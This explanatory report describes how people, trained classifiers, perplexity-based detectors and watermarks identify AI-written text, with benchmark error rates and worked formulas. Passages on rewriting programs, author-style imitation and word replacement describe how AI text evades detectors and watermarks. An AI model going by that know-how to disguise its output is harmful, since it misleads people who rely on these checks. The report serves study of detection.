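Misleading cues also harm the people who display them. In Jakesch and colleagues' main experiments, participants were more likely to suspect that a profile with long words was written by AI, although long words were more common in human profiles. In the group chats, people often described teammates they suspected as fast, repetitive or seemingly scripted. A person who types fast and sticks to the task can easily give that impression.

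The most extreme figure comes from *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, in which human raters judged 30 human-written texts. They called 12 a mixture of human and AI writing, and 13 of the other 18 AI-written. Of 30 texts written entirely by AI, 13 received a definite verdict, and the raters called 10 of those human-written. The study used too few texts to give a reliable false-positive rate, which would be 43% if all 12 "mixture" verdicts meant "human" and 83% if they all meant "AI".

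People can mistake many humans for AIs without being too ready to suspect AI. In the group chats, participants judged most of their teammates to be human, including most of the AIs. They still mistook many humans for AIs because their suspicions had almost no connection with who was an AI. Telling them to be less suspicious would have led them to mistake fewer humans for AIs, but also to catch even fewer AIs.

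### Whether training and feedback help

Experiments disagree on whether correcting people makes them more accurate, as it should if they fail because they misread clues. In an experiment on freelancers' profiles, Jakesch and colleagues told half the participants whether each answer was right. Accuracy in that group was 51.2%, no better than without feedback. The odds ratio for a correct answer was 1.04 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.11), so feedback is unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about three percentage points. A $3 bonus for getting at least 9 of 12 dating profiles right also made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.02).

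In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, by contrast, immediate feedback significantly improved accuracy, corrected participants' ideas about style and readability, and largely eliminated confident errors. Time previously spent using AI had a negligible effect. That fits the earlier chat experiments, though Russell and colleagues' expert readers had become very accurate without any formal training.

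The amount of practice may explain part of the disagreement. Participants in the freelancer experiment judged only 12 profiles, and the most useful cue, repetition, was moderately informative. Feedback on those profiles may not have been enough for them to learn that cue, let alone unlearn several false ones. Penn Engineering's *Real or Fake Text?* describes another experiment, presented in February 2023, in which people did learn to tell machine-generated from human text.

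In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 news items a person judged. After about 30 items it fell, and people increasingly answered "fake", which the study attributes to fatigue. The early rise is weak evidence of learning, because participants made only about two judgments each on average, and the few who judged 20 items may have been more interested or skilled from the start. If the later decline is real, training would work better in short sessions.

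Labelled examples can also help language models. Laubrock put such examples, half human and half AI, before each text. Two examples hardly helped, but sixteen reliably improved the answers in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, although some models still did worse than chance.

Such gains are less certain to carry over to a new AI model or another kind of writing. None of these feedback experiments tested people afterwards on a model they had not practised with. Researchers could check this by training people on one company's model and testing them on another's, with a control group that had practised for just as long without feedback. They should also include human writers in a new style, because trainees might catch more AIs by becoming suspicious of everyone.

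Learning to spot AI in one kind of text can make a judge worse at spotting it in another. In his last experiment, Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to the training of a small language model, OLMo 2 7B. The model became better at judging other newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to label students' chat messages as AI and AI messages as human. Some of the properties that indicated AI in the news articles were more common in the students' messages than in the AI ones. A teacher who has learned to spot AI essays could make the same mistake with a student's text messages.

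## How automated text detectors work and how often they err

Text detectors work in two main ways. Some use a language model to measure how predictable the words are. Others, called trained classifiers, learn to distinguish human from AI writing using labelled examples. On prose of a few hundred words, the best commercial detectors now catch nearly every text that an AI wrote from a simple prompt, and they rarely flag human writing. They miss far more AI texts when the AI has imitated a particular writer or another program has rewritten its output. Developers have also trained these detectors on very little chat.

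### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To measure how predictable a finished text is, a detector runs it through a language model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity sums up these probabilities in one number. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define its logarithm as the average surprise per token:

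log PPL = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

Here L is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. If the model gave the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4. This means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

AI text tends to have low perplexity, because language models mostly generate tokens to which they and similar models assign high probability. People choose less predictable words, so the simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity is below some cut-off.

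This often fails because predictability also depends on the request the writer was answering, which the detector doesn't have. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. In their example, GPT-4 was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Its answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text because a model that hasn't seen the request assigns a low probability to capybaras and black holes appearing together. Conversely, anyone who continues the sequence "1, 2, 3" will probably write "4, 5, 6", so the low perplexity of that answer doesn't show who wrote it.

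### Comparing a passage with altered versions of itself

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by comparing a passage with slightly altered versions of it, which have the same unusual topic. A language model tends to produce wording near a peak of probability, so almost any small change makes the passage less probable. Human wording is not near such a peak, so a small change may make it more or less probable.

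DetectGPT first has a second language model replace random two-word stretches of the passage, covering about 15% of the words, and repeats this to make up to 100 altered versions. The main language model then calculates the probability of the original and of each version. The last step is a subtraction:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

In this formula, x is the original passage, x̃ represents the altered versions, and p is the probability the main model assigns to a passage. Suppose an AI passage has a log probability of −100 and three altered versions have −108, −110 and −112. The altered versions average −110, so d is 10. Suppose a human passage also has a log probability of −100, but its altered versions have −97, −101 and −102. These average −100, so d is 0. The program divides d by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log probabilities and flags the passage if the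 result is above a cut-off. For the AI passage, the standard deviation is 2.

DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training. In these tests, the same model wrote and scored the articles. DetectGPT did worse when a different model scored them, which is usually the case for someone like the bicycle seller, who doesn't know which model a buyer might be. It is also slow because it scores every altered version of a text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids this by comparing each token with others the model could have chosen at the same point.

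### Binoculars

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, deals with the capybara problem by estimating how surprising a text on the same subject would be if a language model had written it. It uses two closely related language models and calculates a ratio:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The numerator of the ratio measures how surprising the text's actual tokens are to a model. The denominator is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. To calculate it, the program takes one model's predictions at each point in the text and measures how surprising they are, on average, to the other model. If the subject makes the next word hard to predict, both numbers rise. Human text usually has a ratio of about 1, because people's word choices surprise a model about as much as the other model's predictions do. AI text has a lower ratio.

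The capybara answer had a log perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, so its log cross-perplexity was about 3.0. Its words were surprising, but less so than a language model's choices would typically have been at those points. Binoculars correctly flagged the answer as AI because its score was below the cut-off of 0.901.

In the original tests, Binoculars detected more than 90% of texts by ChatGPT and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human texts. However, it flags some human texts that language models have largely memorized. Of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested, three fell on the AI side of the cut-off, including the United States Constitution, which scored 0.76.

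Binoculars seems to work much less well on recent models. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested it on texts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast in *GPTZero*, a technical report from the company that sells the detector of that name. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, Binoculars caught 42% of AI essays and 22% of AI creative writing, but under 2% of AI scientific abstracts, paper reviews and product reviews. Fast-DetectGPT did about as badly. The researchers attribute these results to the old language models inside both detectors, whose predictions no longer resemble the writing of current systems. However, GPTZero competes with both detectors, and its researchers ran Binoculars with a different pair of models from the one Hans and colleagues mainly used, so the true decline could be smaller.

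### Trained classifiers

To build a trained classifier, developers collect human texts, generate AI texts with language models and label each text by source. Training then adjusts a neural network's parameters to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The network can learn any differences between the two sets, including irrelevant ones. For example, if the human texts were mostly restaurant reviews and the AI texts mostly essays, the network could score well by learning to recognise essays.

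Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, explain how the detector Pangram avoids this. For each human text, a language model writes a "mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length. For an 80-word, two-star restaurant review, the prompt asks for another of the same length and rating about the same restaurant. Subject and length then don't help distinguish the two texts.

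The company had about 28 million human texts to learn from, but adding more random examples stopped helping after about 40,000 of each kind of writing. Most texts were so easy that the network learned nothing new from them. Emi and Spero therefore looked for difficult ones, using a method called hard-negative mining. ("Negative" here means a human text, and a hard negative is one that the classifier wrongly flags as AI.)

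1. Train a first classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the large collection of human texts and find the ones it flags as AI.
3. Add up to 10,000 of these from each kind of writing to the training set, labelled as human, along with a new AI mirror of each.
4. Train again, and repeat the process until the classifier stops improving.

For example, if the classifier flags a bland but genuine restaurant review, the next version is trained on that review and an AI review of the same restaurant, so it has to use something other than blandness to tell them apart. According to Emi and Spero, this cut the false-positive rate on human texts kept out of training from 2.29% to 0.02%. Most of those texts came from the same collections as the training examples, so new kinds of writing may cause more errors. To test this, the developers left email out of training, but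 their report gives the false-positive rate for email as 0.8% in one place and 0% in another.

GPTZero is also a trained classifier. Adam and colleagues describe a neural network that sorts texts into human, AI and mixed, and scores each sentence. With only two labels, a score of 50% could mean that AI wrote half the text or that the result is uncertain, and the "mixed" label separates these cases. The company changes some low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" results to "human" because a false accusation can harm the writer.

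Some descriptions of GPTZero are out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested several detectors in June 2026, wrote that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness (how much perplexity varies across a text). Emi and Spero say this only of the original version, and GPTZero's own 2026 report contradicts Epoch AI's description. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) likewise describes GPTZero as a neural classifier trained on human and AI texts.

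Companies' tests of their own products tend to favor those products. In Pangram's comparison (Emi and Spero, 2024), Pangram was 99% accurate and GPTZero missed 10% of the AI texts. In GPTZero's comparison (Adam and colleagues, 2026), GPTZero caught at least 97% of the AI texts in all five kinds of writing, while Pangram caught only 87% of the abstracts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) independently compared seven detectors and found Pangram the most accurate, with an average of 98.2%, followed by GPTZero with 90.9%. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, tied with the open-source ImBD at 89.7%. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored lower, which supports GPTZero's claim that they have fallen behind. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers controlled for length.

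### The University of Chicago test

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an old open-source one on 1,992 human texts from before 2020. For each text, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a text on the same topic and of similar length. The table shows the results for two of the detectors, with miss rates averaged over the four models. The last row combines the small groups of texts with under 50 words.

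| Kind of text | Average words | Pangram: human texts flagged | Pangram: AI texts missed | GPTZero: human texts flagged | GPTZero: AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
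| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Any text under 50 words | – | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 9.5% |

Both detectors made more mistakes on shorter texts. GPTZero missed nearly one in ten AI texts of under 50 words, and Originality.ai gave no score for some of them. The worst single result, a 44% miss rate for GPTZero on very short news texts by Claude Opus 4, seems to come from only nine texts, so it means little by itself.

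The results for very short texts may still overstate detectors' accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to write a counterpart to a short blog post that contained a crude joke. It declined and offered to help with other wordplay, and the collection included this refusal as an AI text. A detector can easily recognise a chatbot's standard refusal. Emi and Spero removed AI texts under 50 words from their own benchmark because so many were refusals.

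Jabarian and Imas also gave each detector the best cut-off for each kind of text, chosen using the same texts on which they measured its errors. Pangram's cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. An ordinary user wouldn't know to change it that much. With a cut-off of 0.5 for everything, Pangram flagged none of the human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human texts and missed between 0.3% and 2.9% of the AI ones. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% of the human texts but missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4.

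The open-source detector, trained on GPT-2's writing, was useless. It flagged 95% of the human texts as AI-written with a cut-off of 0.5, and between 31% and 78% even with the best cut-offs. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* gives the latter range as 30% to 69%, which follows the paper's wording but leaves out the higher figure for news in the paper's table. The article otherwise reports the main results correctly.

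### Choosing the false-positive rate first

A detector's cut-off is hard for users to interpret, since 0.9 from one product isn't equivalent to 0.9 from another. Jabarian and Imas propose starting from a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate the user will accept. A school might accept, for example, at most one false accusation per 200 human-written essays. It would then run the detector on essays it knows people wrote, raise the cut-off until no more than 0.5% of them are flagged, and check how many AI-written essays the detector still catches.

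This table shows the share of AI texts that each detector missed under different caps. The ranges cover the four AI models.

| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero went from missing every AI text to missing almost none when the cap on wrongly flagged human texts rose from 0.5% to 1%. Nearly all its scores were at one end of the scale or the other, and about 14 of the 1,992 human texts (0.7%) had the highest possible score. No cut-off could exclude those 14 without also excluding all the AI texts, so GPTZero could flag AI texts only under the 1% cap.

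GPTZero objects that the researchers used the wrong number from its software. They averaged the scores for individual sentences, but the company says a verdict should be based on a separate set of probabilities for the whole document. When the company repeated the test itself, GPTZero flagged one human text as AI and missed 0.7% of the AI texts, while Pangram also flagged one human text and missed 1.1% of the AI texts.

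The objection is plausible, because an average of sentence scores measures something different from a verdict on the whole text. But the company is defending its own product, and it repeated the test with a version from December 2025, four months after the study came out, so the improvement could come partly from a better detector. The company also retested only the ordinary AI texts, not the rewritten ones on which GPTZero did worst.

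GPTZero's *AI Detection* page says that a test result only describes the version tested. For example, Russell and colleagues compared their expert readers with a version of GPTZero from January 2025. Good results may not last, because a company can change its detector without telling users.

How well a policy cap works depends on the human texts used to set the cut-off. A cut-off that flags 0.5% of human-written novels may flag a different share of essays. A small sample also can't show whether a detector meets a very strict cap. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but with 1,992 human texts, a single mistake gives an error rate of 0.05%.

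### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three commercial detectors on text from newer models. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages in two ways, 297 passages each way. In the first, the model received five passages by one of the human writers and wrote something new in the same style. In the second, it received only a plain prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog.

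| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, flagged as AI (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI from a plain prompt, missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AI imitating an author, missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| – blogs (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| – fiction (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| – scientific writing (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors caught almost every AI passage written from a plain prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. Scientific writing accounted for 25 of Pangram's 30 misses and 24 of GPTZero's 32. The highest miss rate was Pangram's on scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it missed 16 of 33. With so few passages, the 95% interval for this rate is about 33% to 65%.

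The detectors caught nearly all the scientific passages from plain prompts, so the genre's conventions, which might make human and AI authors sound alike, can't alone explain the difficulty with scientific writing. Perhaps the five examples removed most of the remaining signs of AI from scientific prose, while AI-written fiction has signs beyond its style. Epoch AI did not test this explanation.

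A superficial change of style may have much less effect. When Hans and colleagues asked a model to write like a pirate, Binoculars missed only about 1% more of its texts. The comparison is loose because the detector was different and the model was older, but writing like a pirate is also quite different from copying how a real person writes.

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, because AI had written the whole passage. If "mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's miss rate on imitations falls from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. These lower figures may be more useful to someone who only wants to know whether AI was involved.

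Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, so it flagged about 10% of the human-written stories. The other two detectors flagged none of the 495 human passages, but their actual false-positive rates could still be as high as about 0.6%. They could be somewhat higher still, because each author contributed five passages and passages by the same author are not fully independent.

Other independent tests support these low rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on plain AI texts by three recent models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the newer Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents. The study also found that false positives became more common on newer texts, which matters because most tests use human writing from before ChatGPT. People may now write more like AI, or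 some of the recent texts classed as human may contain unlabelled AI text.

The same study found that the best general-purpose language models now match trained detectors on prose. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only one of the human documents as AI-written. One of the models cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had shown a strong bias towards answering "human" on German chat messages. The newer models judged one text at a time, so this bias is apparently not a problem for them on longer prose, though it could still be one on chat.

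### Rewritten text

Some programs rewrite AI text to make it look human, and studies conflict on how well detectors can detect the rewritten text. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI texts through one such program. GPTZero had missed at most 7% of the original texts in any group, but it missed 26% to 77% of the rewritten ones. Originality.ai missed 2% to 21% of the rewritten texts, and Pangram missed 0% to 5%.

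Adam and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with 1,000 AI texts altered by a range of techniques and nine commercial services. GPTZero caught 93.5% of these, Originality.ai 57.3% and Pangram 49.7%. However, GPTZero's developer had trained it on examples from the same services. Its competitors may not have had that advantage, and the result doesn't show how well GPTZero would detect text from a service missing from its training data. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes how Pangram's developers also trained their detector on rewritten text, using the same mirror prompts as before.

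*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), which was written without such a commercial interest, tested Pangram on academic texts. Pangram gave high scores to AI versions of the texts, but most of them no longer scored high after rewriting. Pangram's good result in the Chicago test therefore seems to depend on the particular program that Jabarian and Imas used. A detector may do well only on rewriting that resembles its training examples, in which case no single miss rate can apply to all rewritten text.

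Smaller changes to a text weaken detection less. DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.97 on unaltered AI-written news articles. When Mitchell and colleagues had a language model replace increasing shares of the words, the AUROC was still above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of them replaced.

### Text that people and AI wrote together

Many texts are neither purely human nor purely AI, because people ask a chatbot to correct or polish what they have written. Whether such a text counts as AI depends partly on the definition. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain amount, while the benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* use a different criterion. Two detectors can therefore disagree about a polished essay even if both have analysed it correctly.

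GPTZero has a separate category for human writing polished with AI. In the company's own test, it put 90% of 4,631 such texts in the right category, but labelled 5% as AI and 4% as human. On average, the texts it labelled as AI had changed more from the originals, so a writer who accepts many of a chatbot's suggestions is more likely to have the text labelled as entirely AI-written.

Light AI editing is hard to recognise because it has no consistent style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that texts written entirely by AI share measurable stylistic features, but human texts edited by AI do not. Some individual words can still reveal the editing. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human writing, and "consequently" was 21 times as common.

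A detector can estimate how much AI edited a text instead of just labeling it as human or AI. *MixDetect* (2026) does this word by word, and its estimate was higher for the edited version in 99.5% of the pairs of original and AI-edited texts. The estimates correlated at about 0.7 with the amount of text that actually changed. This is good enough to rank texts by how heavily AI edited them, but individual estimates can be far from the true amount.

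Percentages from commercial detectors are easy to misread in the same way. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that a result of 60% AI is a program's output, not an independent measurement of how much of the text AI wrote. Pangram also says in its documentation that its detector is not meant for lists of references or AI translations, which would include an essay that someone writes in French and has a chatbot translate into English.

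### Why the results do not carry over to chat

GPTZero was 77% accurate on Hager and colleagues' single dialogues, far below its results on 500-word passages. The most obvious difference is the amount of text. One person's side of a short chat may total 20 words, in four messages of five words each.

Short texts are a particular problem for methods that average over tokens, because an average of a few tokens varies a lot by chance. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars caught a larger share of AI texts when the texts were longer. A hypothetical detector with a d' of 4 on 500-word passages catches about 95% of AI texts when its cut-off is set to flag 1% of human ones. If every stretch of text adds independent evidence, its d' on 50-word passages is 4/√10, or about 1.3, and it catches only 14% at the same false-positive rate.

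Trained classifiers did much better than this on the shortest texts in the Chicago test, where even GPTZero caught about 90%. But those texts were complete pieces of writing, such as product reviews, while a chat message usually responds to something and makes little sense without it. If the seller asks which day suits the buyer, "Tuesday after work" is an ordinary answer, but a detector given only the buyer's messages can't use the question to judge it. The capybara example has the same problem, except that the missing context there is the prompt.

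Including both sides of the conversation would supply the questions, but if a person is talking to an AI, half the text is then human. A detector could correctly label the chat "mixed" without identifying which speaker is the AI. If the detector averages over the whole chat, the human half makes the AI half harder to notice. GPTZero's accuracy on pairs of transcripts fell slightly when Hager and colleagues included the interrogator's words, so the seller should probably submit only the buyer's messages.

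The detectors' training data also appears to contain little human chat. GPTZero's training collection has over 28 million documents, including 16 million news texts, but only 32,000 conversations, all labelled AI. A network trained on this data could learn to treat the conversational format itself as a sign of AI, unless its developers correct for this. The human texts that Emi and Spero list for Pangram include no chat. The closest are 16,000 emails and a million question-and-answer texts, most of which are probably longer and more carefully written than a chat message.

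GPTZero's precautions against false accusations may also matter more for chats, because a verdict based on 20 words is likely to be uncertain. If GPTZero labels the buyer human, that may only be because the text was too short to justify any other label.

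## What a watermark can and cannot show

A watermark is a pattern that the company running a language model adds to the model's text by changing how its software chooses tokens. Detectors such as GPTZero instead look for unintended differences between human and AI writing. Readers can't see a watermark because the text consists of ordinary words in a normal order. The company detects it with a test that uses a secret key. This test can be very accurate on a long passage, but most chat messages are too short for it, and many AI systems have no watermark.

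### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme that is simple enough to work through by hand. A language model calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens from scores, and the watermark changes these scores just before the software draws a token:

1. The software puts the previous token through a keyed hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token and key.
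2. It uses this number to divide the whole vocabulary into "green" tokens and "red" ones. The green share, g, is often a half.
3. It adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token and then draws the next token as usual.

In one experiment, the researchers added 2 to the score of each green token, which multiplies its weight by about 7.4. If a green token and a red one would otherwise have been equally likely, the green one has an 88% chance of being chosen over the red one. The split between green and red changes after every token, so the same word can be green in one place and red in another.

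To test a text, someone with the key repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require access to the model. A person who knows nothing of the divisions will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, so the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. The table applies the formula to watermarked texts in which 65% of the tokens are green and g is 0.5.

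| Tokens | Green by chance | Green at 65% | z | Chance of such a z without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 16.25 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 178 | 89 | 115.7 | 4.0 | 0.003% |
| 400 | 200 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a cut-off of z = 4, which this text reaches at about 178 tokens. A 25-token chat message has a z of 1.5, and a bicycle seller who treated that as proof would wrongly accuse about one human buyer in 15. To keep false positives below 1%, the seller would need at least 19 green tokens out of 25, and only 17% of the watermarked messages would have that many.

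The seller could test all the buyer's messages together. A token is usually about three quarters of a word, so 178 tokens is roughly 130 words, or 26 messages of five words each.

### Why predictable text carries less signal

The watermark depends on the model having more than one likely next word. After "Barack", a model may give "Obama" a probability of 99%. If "Obama" is red and all the alternatives are green, the extra 2 points raise the alternatives' combined probability from 1% to only about 7%, so the model will almost certainly still write "Obama". Adding more points would produce more green tokens but also more mistakes.

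Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested about 500 passages of 200 tokens written by a small model, OPT-1.3B. On average, 80% of the tokens were green, and the test detected 98.4% of the passages. Most of the passages it missed were predictable texts, including some that the model had memorised from human writing. The test detected all of the passages in the three quarters with the least predictable wording.

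Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the full name forty times gains forty green tokens from a single coincidence. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own distribution and selects one through a competition among them, rather than changing the probabilities directly. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method.

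The appendix to Desyatirikov's *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial watermark, describes a tournament that chooses each token of the text. With m secret keys, the tournament has m rounds and 2^m candidate tokens, so three keys require eight candidates. In each round, the software calculates a value of 0 or 1 for every remaining candidate from that round's key, the candidate itself and the last few tokens of the text. It then compares the candidates in pairs and advances the one with a 1, or picks one at random if their values are the same. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

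When two different words compete in a round, each has an equal chance of a 0 or a 1. The winner has a 1 unless both drew 0, so its chance of having a 1 is 3/4. If both candidates are the same word, as they usually are after "Barack", that word wins either way and the chance is 1/2. The test recalculates the 0s and 1s for a finished text and averages them. The average is about 1/2 for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text, and the difference is larger when the candidates differed more often.

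The tournament can leave the probabilities of any single answer unchanged, because a word is as likely to have a 1 as a 0 when averaged over all possible keys. Nature Asia's summary of the paper calls this the non-distorting mode. Another mode makes the watermark easier to detect but makes the writing somewhat worse.

Google tried the non-distorting mode in its chatbot Gemini by watermarking some responses and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of unwatermarked responses. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no significant difference. This is good evidence that users didn't mind the watermark, but the experiment did not measure how often the detection test finds it.

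### How often the test finds the mark

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured detection with Google's public SynthID-Text code on two open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used answers to 500 open-ended questions and the simplest form of the test, which averages the tournament values. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several schemes on longer texts. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its newer watermark, textGrain, on passages about psychology.

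| Watermark | Source of the figures | Tokens | False-positive target | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tokens | Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 200 | 0.003% | 98% |
| SynthID-Text | Nemecek and colleagues | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text | Nemecek and colleagues | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
| SynthID-Text | Dao and colleagues | 1,000 | 1% | 98% |
| textGrain | Rijo | 200 | 1% | 80% |
| textGrain | Rijo | 400 | 1% | 95% |

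The table shows the effect of length, but it can't be used to rank the schemes because the models and subjects differ. OPT-1.3B is an old model and was continuing news articles, so it probably had more plausible words to choose from than a modern assistant has when answering a question. Its watermark also distorts the model's probabilities. OpenAI says textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison.

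Watermarks are much harder to detect in computer code, which has to be exact. On 364 programming problems, Nemecek and colleagues' test had an AUROC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. OpenAI also found lower detection rates for mathematics.

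Chat messages are somewhere in between. "Tuesday after work" has several natural alternatives, but a person who asks for a phone number expects one particular answer. None of these tests used casual conversation, so the detection rate for a chat of a given length is unknown.

### What "undetectable" means

Some researchers describe their watermarks as undetectable, but whoever has the key can still find them. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, calls a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the watermarked model from the same model without a watermark, even after asking it many questions of their choice and using any realistic amount of computing power. Such a watermark can't noticeably lower the quality of the writing, because people could then recognise the watermarked model by its worse answers.

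The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions about which calculations are too hard for any real computer. For example, *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme and a theoretical one that is undetectable under such assumptions.

This is a much higher standard than being invisible to readers. A watermark may leave every answer looking normal and still be detectable across many answers. Nemecek and colleagues explain that with one fixed key, a model's replies to the same question are more alike than they would otherwise be.

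Desyatirikov looked for traces of a watermark in Anthropic's Claude models without having the key. He asked the models to write out a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. In a scheme like SynthID-Text, the last few tokens affect which words the key favours, so changing only the final digit should shift the choice of fruit. In September 2026, when Claude Sonnet 5 had no watermark, how often it chose its most common fruit varied by 12 percentage points depending on the final digit. By November, Anthropic had listed the model as watermarked, and the rate varied by 47 points on the same prompts. The pattern closely resembled that of other watermarked Claude models.

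The change probably came from the watermark, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, though it gained a watermark in the same period, while an unmarked open-weight model varied by 59 points. Desyatirikov's main statistical test on Claude Sonnet 5 also missed the threshold he had set in advance. An older test of this kind found no traces in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic describes as watermarked, so failing to find traces is also weak evidence that a model has no watermark. Experiments like these can at best show that a model has a watermark, but without the key they can't show whether that model wrote a particular message.

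### False positives

In theory, a watermark test has a known false-positive rate, whereas the makers of ordinary detectors can only estimate theirs from samples of human text. Dao and colleagues found that this advantage is smaller than it looks, because the usual calculation gives the average rate over all possible keys, but a company chooses one key and uses it for everyone. If nine keys in ten never flagged a human text and the tenth flagged 10% of them, the average rate would be 1%, but a company using the tenth key would wrongly flag 10% of human texts.

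The researchers tested several watermarks, each with 1,000 keys, on up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections. The target false-positive rate was 1%. For the green-token scheme, the average rate across keys stayed below 1% on every collection, but on the worst collection, about 15% of the keys had a rate above 1.5%. These keys happen to make some common word pairs green, which raises the number of green tokens in almost everything people write. SynthID-Text and textGrain have fewer bad keys because their choices depend on the four preceding tokens instead of one, and any particular run of four tokens is rarer.

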